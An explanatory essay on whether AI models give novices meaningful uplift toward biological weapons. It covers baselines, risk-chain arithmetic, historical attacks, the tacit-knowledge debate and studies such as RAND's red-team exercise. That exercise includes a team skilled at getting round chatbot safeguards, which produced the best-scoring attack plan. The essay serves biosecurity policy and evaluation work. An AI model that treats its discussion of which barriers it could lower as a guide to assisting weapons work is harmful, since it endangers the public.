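# AI models, novices and biological weapons: the evidence, and why the risk is ranked above cyberattacks

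## What does it mean for a model to enable a novice to make a biological weapon?

Biological weapons use living organisms, or toxins that organisms produce, to cause disease or death. Making them has usually taken trained people, equipment and time, so mostly states and a few well-resourced groups have been able to do it. Since 2023, researchers, governments and AI companies have argued over whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could make it easier for people without that training.

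The first claim often comes with a second, that this misuse would be graver than the use of AI in cyberattacks. Both claims have shaped company policy. Anthropic's post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) notes that every safety framework from a frontier AI company refers to biological risk. It places the danger among low-probability, high-impact scenarios.

### Four claims in one sentence

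"AI could enable a novice to make a biological weapon" can mean at least four things. The weakest reading is that a model, like a good university library, can supply dangerous facts, such as correct answers to questions about how viruses behave in a laboratory. A stronger reading is that the model helps someone write a plan by selecting the relevant facts, discarding the wrong ones and putting the steps in order. A still stronger reading is that the model helps someone carry out laboratory work, where tacit knowledge (skill that comes with practice and is hard to put in writing) may matter as much as instructions. The last reading is that the model raises the chance of a real attack, which also depends on how many people want to try, what they can obtain and whether anyone notices them.

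Each reading needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can test the first with exam questions, the second by having experts grade plans, and the third only by watching people handle physical material in a wet lab. No experiment can test the fourth directly. Anthropic separates quiz answers, written plans and laboratory help. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, want a finer division, with separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Much of the scepticism concerns the gap between these readings. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that the usual tests arguably miss the physical bottlenecks on which the most sceptical positions rest.

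The readings also do not fall into a simple order. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that an AI assistant could make a laboratory feat look more achievable, so that more people try it and one of them is more likely to succeed. The risk of an attack would then rise even if the assistant made nobody more skilled. A chatbot could also set a would-be attacker back, because its confident errors may mislead them and waste months of work.

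### Uplift depends on the comparison

The usual term for a model's contribution is uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative. The alternative is the baseline, and it is most often the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ask whether people perform better with a model than with internet-only resources. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study from Amazon, likewise compare model users with people who have only public tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual grouping of weapons of mass destruction.)

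An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose 1,000 people without laboratory training attempt a demanding but harmless lab procedure, and 8 succeed with both the internet and a model. The table compares that result with how many of the same people might have succeeded with other help.

| Alternative to the model | Successes per 1,000 with the alternative | Relative effect of the model | Absolute effect of the model |
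|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook | 1 | 8 times as many | +0.7 percentage points |
| The internet alone | 2 | 4 times as many | +0.6 percentage points |
| An expert adviser in the room | 40 | one fifth as many | −3.2 percentage points |

A newspaper could truthfully report either that the model quadrupled the novices' success rate or that 992 out of 1,000 novices failed with the model's help. Whether six extra successes per thousand attempts is alarming depends on how many people try and how much harm each success would do. The expected number of extra successes is 0.06 if ten people try in a decade and six if a thousand do.

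Suppose that a trained team succeeds 40 percent of the time without the model and 50 percent of the time with it. Its relative gain is only 25 percent, but its absolute gain is ten percentage points, far more than any novice in the table receives. Chan and colleagues expect states and similarly equipped groups, whose baseline is already high, to get less relative uplift than novices, though that uplift may matter more in absolute terms. A single uplift figure for all users would hide this difference between novices and trained groups.

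Even the internet is not a fully stable baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI and that parts of the web are filled with AI-written text, so a control group limited to the internet may still receive AI help. Participants can also use a commercial chatbot at home after the session. OpenAI instead uses a baseline with a fixed date, comparing its models with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

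Comparing a new model with today's internet measures only what the model adds to everything already available, including earlier models. If each model in a series added a little to the last, no single comparison would look serious. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline captures the accumulated change, but it may credit a new model with help that anyone could already get elsewhere.

Organisations also define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that RAND, a research institute, counts any increase in human performance from AI access as uplift, whereas the UK's AI safety institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors. In the 2024 usage that the paper cites, OpenAI meant a change in performance from one model version to the next, with no human participants involved. The paper adds that the word "uplift"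 implies an improvement, although a trial may find no effect or a negative one.

Researchers must also decide what counts as doing better. Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift, where the model helps someone create a plan from nothing, from revisionist uplift, where it improves a plan the person already has. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) ties the measure to the imagined attacker, so the test for a well-funded group would differ from the test for a lone, low-skilled person with little money. For the lone person, success might simply mean completing the procedure with poor supplies and no new equipment.

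### Who counts as a novice

In this debate, "novice" usually means someone with basic technical education but little or no laboratory training, though the exact definition varies between policies and studies. OpenAI's wording, as AI Lab Watch quotes it, is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic, in an earlier version of its safety policy, referred to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

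Gupta and colleagues define a novice more exactly. Participants in their biological scenarios needed at least one completed college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science, but anyone with an undergraduate degree in biology counted as too expert. A recent biology graduate is a novice under Anthropic's wording but not under Amazon's. The study set no minimum for nuclear scenarios. These differences affect how to interpret any result, because someone who knows some biology can ask better questions and is more likely to spot a wrong answer.

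### What kind of weapon, and what kind of AI

A known threat is a biological or chemical weapon of a kind that already exists or that someone has described. A novel threat is of a kind that has not existed before. Much of the knowledge needed for a known threat already exists in scattered form, and a model would help by collecting and explaining it. A novel threat requires new research, and someone would have to show that the result works. Chan and colleagues stress that a new genetic sequence is not dangerous in itself, because an organism needs several other properties to cause large-scale harm. OpenAI's wording on novices covers only known threats, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a separate threshold for novel weapons.

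Company policies often group biological and chemical weapons together. Unlike chemicals, some biological agents reproduce and spread from person to person, so the harm can grow after the release. This difference matters greatly for ranking the risks. The Amazon study also counts toxins from living organisms as biological weapons, although they do not spread by infection. It set its minimum at 100 casualties, so "a biological weapon" can mean a local poisoning or a pandemic. Arguments about the worst cases mainly concern agents that spread between people.

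Two kinds of AI model are relevant here. Chatbots are general-purpose models that work mainly with text. Biological design tools, a term Sandbrink introduced, are models trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, and scientists use them to predict or design biological molecules. Sandbrink argues that chatbots mainly lower the barriers to misuse by making existing knowledge accessible to more people. The main concern with design tools is that they increase the maximum possible harm, because they might let already skilled people create something worse than nature has produced. He described many of these risks as still speculative. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes help with planning from help with design.

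A chatbot is easier for a novice to use than a specialised biological tool because it explains its answers in ordinary language. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, describes looking up a half-remembered protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure-prediction tool, and understanding little of the results. This difference may not last. The article also cites Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who expects that people will soon put biological questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results.

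### The risk chain

An attack requires success at a sequence of stages, and a model may help with some and not with others. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, call this a risk chain. In their model an actor must pass through each of N steps between the intention and the biological event. In general terms the stages are forming the intent, choosing a weapon and a target, obtaining what the weapon requires, producing it, preparing it for use and releasing it, all without being stopped or falling ill. If p₁ is the chance of passing the first stage, p₂ the chance of passing the second for someone who has passed the first, and so on, the chance of completing the chain is their product:

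P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

Two invented cases show why people who accept this picture still disagree. In the first, an attacker must complete five stages, each with an even chance of success, and gets through all five about 3 times in 100. If a model raises the chance at every stage to 60 percent, the total rises to nearly 8 in 100, so modest help at each stage multiplies the risk by about two and a half. In the second case, one stage has a 1 percent chance of success and the other four have 50 percent. The total is 1 in 1,600, and even perfect assistance at the four easier stages cannot raise it above 1 in 100. Those who worry most tend to expect something like the first case, while many sceptics expect something like the second, usually with laboratory work as the hard stage that written advice cannot make easier.

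Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that most evaluations of AI models focus on design and production in the laboratory, and that the operational side of an attack is less well understood.

### How the concern reached policy in 2023

An exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) brought this worry to public attention. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes three groups of three or four students and instructors without scientific training, who had one hour with GPT-4 and several other chatbots. ("Dual-use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends.) They were asked to find out whether the chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within the hour, the chatbots had suggested four viruses that experts already regarded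 as potential pandemic threats, explained in outline how laboratories produce them, and advised on obtaining materials and skilled help. The paper concluded that once scientists credibly identified pandemic-class agents, language models would make them widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

That conclusion went well beyond what the exercise could support. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative classroom exercise, without repeated prompts or detailed records. They conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert reliably to a pandemic and that none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause one, though they attributed this mainly to gaps in public knowledge about suitable agents. Sandbrink and Gupta and colleagues both note the lack of a control group. Participants could also use search engines on their own devices, so we cannot tell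 how much the chatbots contributed to the result. No one did any laboratory work. The exercise is fair evidence that the chatbots of 2023 could supply dangerous facts and arrange some of them into the outline of a plan.

It nonetheless appeared as AI companies and the US government were beginning to act on such risks. OpenAI had already run a prototype of pre-release risk testing on GPT-4, according to Sandbrink. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that in July 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised national security risks from AI in testimony to the US Senate, and that the company joined White House commitments that included internal and external security testing. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from September 2023, according to the policy's changelog. In October President Biden signed an executive order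 on AI that, according to Chan and colleagues, called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework late that year, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. President Trump later rescinded Biden's order, but the companies kept biological risk in their policies.

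### What counts as an AI-enabled cyberattack

An AI-enabled cyberattack is one in which an AI model does a material part of the work, such as finding a weakness, writing the malicious code or operating inside the victim's network. A person may direct every step, or set the goal and leave most of the steps to the model. An attack that AI agents begin without any person intending it is a failure of control rather than misuse, although it can still show what models can do. Cyber capabilities are also dual-use. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes models that can both strengthen defences and enable attacks at new speed and scale.

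The four readings of "enable" differ less for cyberattacks, because an attacker can immediately run code that a model writes, with no laboratory work. Analysts also have far more cyberattacks to study. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at CSET, told Transformer that there is a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks, but fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history. With so few cases, she said, it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has stopped people from using biological weapons.

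## Why have biological attacks been rare, and which barriers could AI lower?

Terrorists have rarely killed anyone with a biological weapon. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, an essay based on interviews with biosecurity practitioners, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked Tokyo with nerve gas in 1995, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No biological attack on that scale has followed.

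Biological attacks may have been rare because would-be attackers lacked the ability, or because few people with the ability wanted to use it. The difference matters because AI can give people knowledge far more easily than it can make them want to kill.

### Four cases

In 1984 members of the Rajneesh movement, a religious group in Oregon, contaminated salad bars with bacteria to influence a local election. The attack made people ill but killed nobody. It suggests that a small organised group can cause local harm without a state's resources, but not that such a group could make a weapon capable of killing thousands.

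The anthrax letters sent to the news media and the US Congress killed five people. The sender seems to have been Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher. If so, he didn't need a large budget or an organisation because he already had the professional training.

Aum Shinrikyo is more informative, because the same group tried both biological and chemical weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties and millions of dollars to spend on weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. In 1990 and 1993 the cult released large amounts of material it hoped would cause mass death. Apparently nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves. The cult's leader reportedly concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism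 were a trick to make groups like his waste effort.

The cult's nerve agent, sarin, did work. Its attack on the Tokyo underground killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Transformer gives 14 deaths and 50 severe injuries.

Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons programmes had the same leader, the same wealthy cult behind them and the same need for secrecy, so these factors alone cannot explain why only the chemical programme succeeded. Much of what outsiders know about the programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on accounts from key insiders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, attributed the different outcomes to the materials. He said a suitably trained person can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but growing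 bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

Bleek blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, so a more careful group might get further. He also thinks that even if the cult had overcome the obstacle that probably stopped its biological programme, the programme would have failed because of other problems in production and release. Advice from a model might have corrected some of these mistakes, but it would have had to correct most of them for anyone to be harmed.

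The Soviet Union worked on a different scale, with research institutes, production plants and state money. Outsiders knew very little about its programme until a scientist defected in 1989, according to the Arms Control Association, so the public record of biological weapons work may be incomplete elsewhere too. Even with Soviet resources, the work was slow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a plant in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce a weapon, although the institute that designed it had supplied samples and extensive protocols. The plant's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of further testing.

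The Soviet case suggests that money and organisation can produce biological weapons, though slowly, and shows that having them need not lead to an attack. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviet programme never used its weapons operationally. The publication cites the revulsion such weapons inspire and the risk that a disease will spread back to the attacker. Cross and Carus (2025) consider military usefulness and bureaucracy, as well as technology, in asking why states adopt biological weapons.

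### The tacit-knowledge argument

The best-known explanation for these failures is that written instructions leave out too much. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a book based on archives and interviews with former US and Soviet weapons scientists, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that developing biological weapons is slow and expensive, and rarely achieves what its sponsors expect. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they react to their surroundings and to how people handle them. Experience with one organism may help little with another.

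In Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she illustrates tacit knowledge with an example from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western laboratories could not match, and some Western scientists thought the Soviets had made them up. The test involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a visiting scientist showed British colleagues that his laboratory had greased the thread with oil from human skin instead of animal grease. Even after seeing this technique, the British scientists needed about a year to reproduce the results.

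She describes a similar problem in biology. A Belgian researcher mastered one technique over about a year in a New York laboratory but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because of local conditions that nobody had measured. Experts can also overlook how much they know. A former Soviet weapons scientist first told her that terrorists could easily make a biological weapon, but when she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he concluded that it was not so simple.

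Some tacit knowledge is divided among the members of a team, so no one person has all of it. This is a problem for a lone attacker, and secrecy makes it harder for groups to share what their members know. In the article *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that covert programmes restrict the spread of knowledge among their own staff. A group that splits up its work to avoid discovery also stops its members from learning from each other.

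She therefore objects to the fears about AI, arguing that a novice cannot tell whether a model's advice is correct, and that even correct advice does not provide the skill to act on it. She adds that people have made similar warnings about new technologies since the 1980s. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes a 2008 article describing an imagined world where almost anyone of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage.

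Those failed predictions are a reason for caution, but earlier technologies could not answer a user's questions. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries less about fixed knowledge than about interactive help. He compares this help to technical support for someone who does not understand computers, except that it would last weeks or months.

### SecureBio's reply

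The most direct reply to the tacit-knowledge argument comes from Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, which SecureBio published in October. They and their co-authors object to using one term for everything from handling basic equipment to an expert's judgement. Earlier researchers had divided tacit knowledge into three types:

- **Weak tacit knowledge** is judgement that experts could write down but often have not.
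- **Somatic tacit knowledge** is muscle memory and other bodily skill.
- **Communal tacit knowledge** exists in the shared practices of a group.

This classification explains why some knowledge is hard to pass on, but not how long a newcomer needs to acquire it, so the SecureBio team estimates that time for different skills.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
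| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment, scale or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so society should not rely on people's inexperience for protection. They note that US universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology.

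These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills when they have teachers and working equipment. They are weaker evidence that someone could learn alone and in secret. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that such skills come from hands-on mentorship. Olvera also notes in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that calling a technician to repair a broken machine could expose a secret laboratory.

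The two sides disagree mainly about which skills an attacker needs, and less about how long each takes to learn. The three years of adaptation at the plant in Kazakhstan fit SecureBio's own estimate of months to years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks every new site requires such adaptation and every stage requires its own expertise. Jia and colleagues think a dangerous outcome may not require the hardest skills. The Soviet timetable may overstate the difficulty for a small group, because the Soviets were producing weapons for a state arsenal. Aum's failure is better evidence for the sceptics, since the cult had money, some relevant training and several years. A 2025 trial of novices in a laboratory tests the question more directly than these examples do.

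In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further than SecureBio and conclude that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb, and they report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology task.

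Neither piece of evidence fully supports that conclusion. The bomb required chemistry, which Danzig considered easier than biology to do from instructions. The bomber, Anders Breivik, also advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained any. The conversations show what the models could explain, but they don't show whether a novice could have done the work.

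A model can most easily lower barriers that consist of information, such as finding and organising relevant research and planning a project. It might help with troubleshooting if a novice can recognise and describe what went wrong. It can speed up practice but cannot replace it, and it helps less with equipment, a reliable team or controls such as DNA order screening. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly distinguishes informational barriers from those that depend on materials or tacit knowledge. It warns that laboratory automation could turn some physical barriers into informational ones, which AI could then lower.

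### Ability and motive

Even if many more people could make a biological weapon, few might want to. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people do not want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". Attacks remain extremely rare even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences each year, so skill is clearly not enough to lead someone to attack.

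About 25 years ago, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that new technologies would let small groups cause destruction that had once required large facilities and rare materials. He called this "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Amodei builds on Joy's argument, reasoning that mass killing requires both ability and motive, and that the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has years of education, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose, all of which people who want to kill large numbers of strangers usually lack.

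Exceptions exist but are rare. Amodei names Ivins, Aum Shinrikyo and Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Amodei fears that AI would give an expert's ability to people who have the motive but lack the discipline to train for years.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the ability to carry out a biological attack and one in a million of them has the motive. The expected number of people with both is 0.01. If a model extends the ability to ten million people, among whom the motive is ten times as common, the expected number rises to 100. Of this 10,000-fold increase, a factor of 1,000 comes from the larger group and a factor of ten from including people who are less restrained than those who already had the skill.

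Nobody knows how many people have the means to misuse viral genomes. Olvera asked two experts to estimate the number of Americans who do. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, with more in the private sector. The other estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed about how difficult one laboratory stage is and whether colleagues would notice unauthorised work at night.

Amodei also says the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely seen anyone make, is that models may be useful in principle to people who would never use them to build a biological weapon. Most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and they may not have the patience for a project lasting months, even with a model guiding them. A biological weapon could infect the attacker, is hard to direct at chosen victims and does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people.

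Olvera strengthens this objection by arguing that people who intend harm usually choose the tool most likely to achieve their aim, and for almost any aim, something other than a disease would work better. AI also makes the alternatives easier, so it may not change their choice.

Amodei replies that this is "very flimsy protection" because motives can change, ideologically driven terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have spent a long time preparing, and one person with a rare motive is enough for an attack. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has a reason to prefer biological weapons. Amodei would bet against an attack as soon as the means become widely available, but he is concerned about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

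History partly supports both sides. Aum wanted mass death and was patient enough to keep trying after repeated failures. But it was an organised movement with an apocalyptic creed, and there is no comparable case of a disturbed individual working for months on a biological weapon.

### The arithmetic of the chain

To carry out an attack, someone must complete every stage of the risk chain. Olvera imagines seven stages, each with an even chance of success. The chance of completing them all is 0.5⁷, or 0.8 percent. If a model raises the chance of success to 75 percent at three of the stages, the overall chance becomes 0.5⁴ × 0.75³, or 2.6 percent. Olvera concludes that the overall chance stays extremely low when a model helps with only some stages. That is true of a single attempt, but the model's help also more than triples the chance of success.

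| Assumption about the seven stages | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| Each has a 50 percent chance | 0.8 percent |
| A model raises three of them to 75 percent | 2.6 percent |
| A model makes three of them certain | 6.3 percent |
| One has a 0.1 percent chance and the rest are certain | 0.1 percent |
| Each has a 50 percent chance, with three independent tries | 39 percent |
| Half the attackers have a 90 percent chance at every stage, the other half 10 percent | 24 percent |

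If three of the seven stages were certain to succeed, an attacker could fail at only the other four. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a biological design tool, describes easing several stages as effectively shortening the chain. One very hard stage would still keep the overall chance of success low, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest stage is the main limit on attackers.

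Repeated attempts make success more likely. If 100 people independently try a chain with a 0.8 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 54 percent. If the chain has a 2.6 percent chance of success, that rises to about 93 percent. One attacker may also retry a stage after failing. With three independent tries at a 50 percent chance each, the attacker has an 87.5 percent chance of passing a stage and a 39 percent chance of passing seven such stages.

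In practice, however, repeated attempts are seldom independent. Someone who has misunderstood a procedure will probably fail for the same reason next time, as Aum's record suggests. A model that could identify the mistake would make each new attempt more useful, so its troubleshooting might matter more than its initial instructions.

Stages are also linked because a competent attacker is more likely to pass each one. In the table's last row, the average chance of passing each stage is still 50 percent, and multiplying those averages gives a 0.8 percent chance of passing them all. But the attackers who pass the first stage are mostly the competent ones, so 82 percent of them pass the second. The true chance of passing every stage is about 24 percent, roughly thirty times as high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reduces this error by estimating the stages separately for attackers of different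 skill.

The paper also corrects for stages that people can pass in more than one way. If three independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent. Entering 20 percent for that stage would understate the risk.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real attackers. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed models or empirical analyses of how better access to information raises the risk across the whole chain. The stages also affect one another in ways that can lower the overall chance of success. Each retry takes time and creates another chance of discovery, and precautions against discovery make learning harder. In 1990, when police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities.

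## What do written tests and planning exercises show?

Most of the evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from what researchers call in silico work, which is done entirely on a computer, such as answering exam questions or drafting plans. In early 2024 two experiments found no clear benefit from having a chatbot. Two years later, novices with newer models outscored specialists on three exams, but trained biologists who planned with a model still made errors that would have ruined the work.

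### The first experiments with a control group

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise that had a control group, unlike the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT. Each of twelve three-person teams of researchers planned an attack on behalf of an invented group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. In each of the four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models, so these were not teams of novices.

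Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), half of them judging the biology and half the operation. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biology and operation scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other scores lower this way than it would with an ordinary average. One team scored 4.50 for its operation and 1.25 for its biology, so its overall score was 2.37 instead of 2.88.

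RAND also added three teams with a different mix of skills, all of which had a chatbot.

| Team | Number of teams | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 |
| Internet and chatbot A | 4 | 3.64 |
| Internet and chatbot B | 4 | 2.96 |
| Chatbot, but little knowledge of biology or language models | 2 | 1.69 |
| Chatbot, and skill in getting round its safeguards | 1 | 5.24 |

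Across the twelve main teams, those with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than those without. If the chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time (p = 0.64). The control group had only four teams, so the published figures are consistent with an effect anywhere from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. No team wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory.

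The chatbots also had their safeguards on. Chatbot A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. Chatbot B answered more readily, but its users had to check what it told them. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what those chatbots would give an attacker than of what the underlying models knew.

The three extra teams suggest that people's skills mattered more than the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues credit the highest-scoring team's result mainly to careful reading of published research. Fewer graders scored that team's plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The two teams closest to novices produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. A chatbot did not make up for their lack of knowledge, but RAND had no similar team without one, so we can't tell whether it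 helped them at all.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage from choosing a threat to releasing it, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

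On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Only the experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, so their larger gain may have come from their knowledge or from the different version.

OpenAI acknowledged that a sample of 100 people could reveal only very large effects, and thought the model might have helped the experts. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither experiment was conclusive. Their reassuring results are also out of date, because later models contain far more knowledge of biology.

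### Models and experts on a virology exam

The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) from SecureBio, is one of the most widely cited measures of that knowledge. Its 322 questions concern practical laboratory work, and many ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. They cover dual-use methods but leave out openly hazardous material. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces another biosecurity benchmark, describes the test as a step closer to laboratory work than questions that only require recall.

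Experts average about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. Zhang and colleagues note that in 2025 the leading model already did better than 94 percent of them. In April 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, and the model scored 52.0 percent, higher than any expert who had taken the test. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4 percent, according to Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model.

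Strict marking helps explain why the experts averaged only 22 percent. Each question lists several statements, and candidates earn the mark only if they select every correct one and no others. Someone who judges each of five statements correctly three times out of four will get the whole question right only 24 percent of the time. The experts also had just 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues. They could use the internet, so the test did not rely on memory alone, but a virologist with a failed experiment would normally have more time and someone to consult.

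### Novices take the exams

A model's high score does not show that a novice can make use of the model. To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people difficult biology tasks from eight benchmarks, including the virology test. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually completed one long computing task each, with or without models. The models dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and participants could consult several at once. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

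The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, is an odds ratio (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). It compares the odds of a correct answer, not the percentages of correct answers. Novices without models answered about 5 percent of questions correctly, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 to 19, or an accuracy of about 18 percent for novices with models. That is about three and a half times the accuracy without models, but novices with models still got more than four in five questions wrong. From the same 5 percent baseline, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy between 12 and 27 percent.

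Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that have expert scores. But on the main exams the novices had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the experts, so the results don't show that novices with models could match experts under the same conditions. Strict marking also exaggerates the differences between groups. The table shows the accuracy on individual statements that would produce each virology test score, assuming that each question has five statements and that the chance of judging each one correctly is equal and independent.

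| Who took the virology test | Whole questions correct | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Someone guessing at random | 3% | 50% |
| Novices with the internet | 5% | 55% |
| Experts with the internet | 22% | 74% |
| Novices with models | 28% | 77% |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57% | 89% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because real questions have four to ten statements and the novices answered only 60 of the 322 questions. It suggests that novices with the internet did little better than guessing, and that models raised them to about the level of the experts. This is a large gain, but less dramatic than a fivefold rise in the score.

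The written results also come from ten people, and another ten may get different results. Most of the ten were paid staff working on site, and some participants in the study had experience testing language models, so the ten may have been better at using models than most novices.

Models improved scores on every benchmark except a long virology task, for which the researchers gave participants the published paper that the task was based on. Participants without models scored 58 percent and those with models 53 percent, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants didn't need to search the literature because they already had the paper. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right source, and the advantage shrinks once someone has it. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the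 models refused some requests.

Novices also had trouble recognising their own mistakes. When participants said they were completely certain, they were right about 45 percent of the time with models and 35 percent without. Models therefore made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy, but still a poor one. This supports Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that a novice cannot tell whether a model's advice is correct.

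### Plans written with Claude

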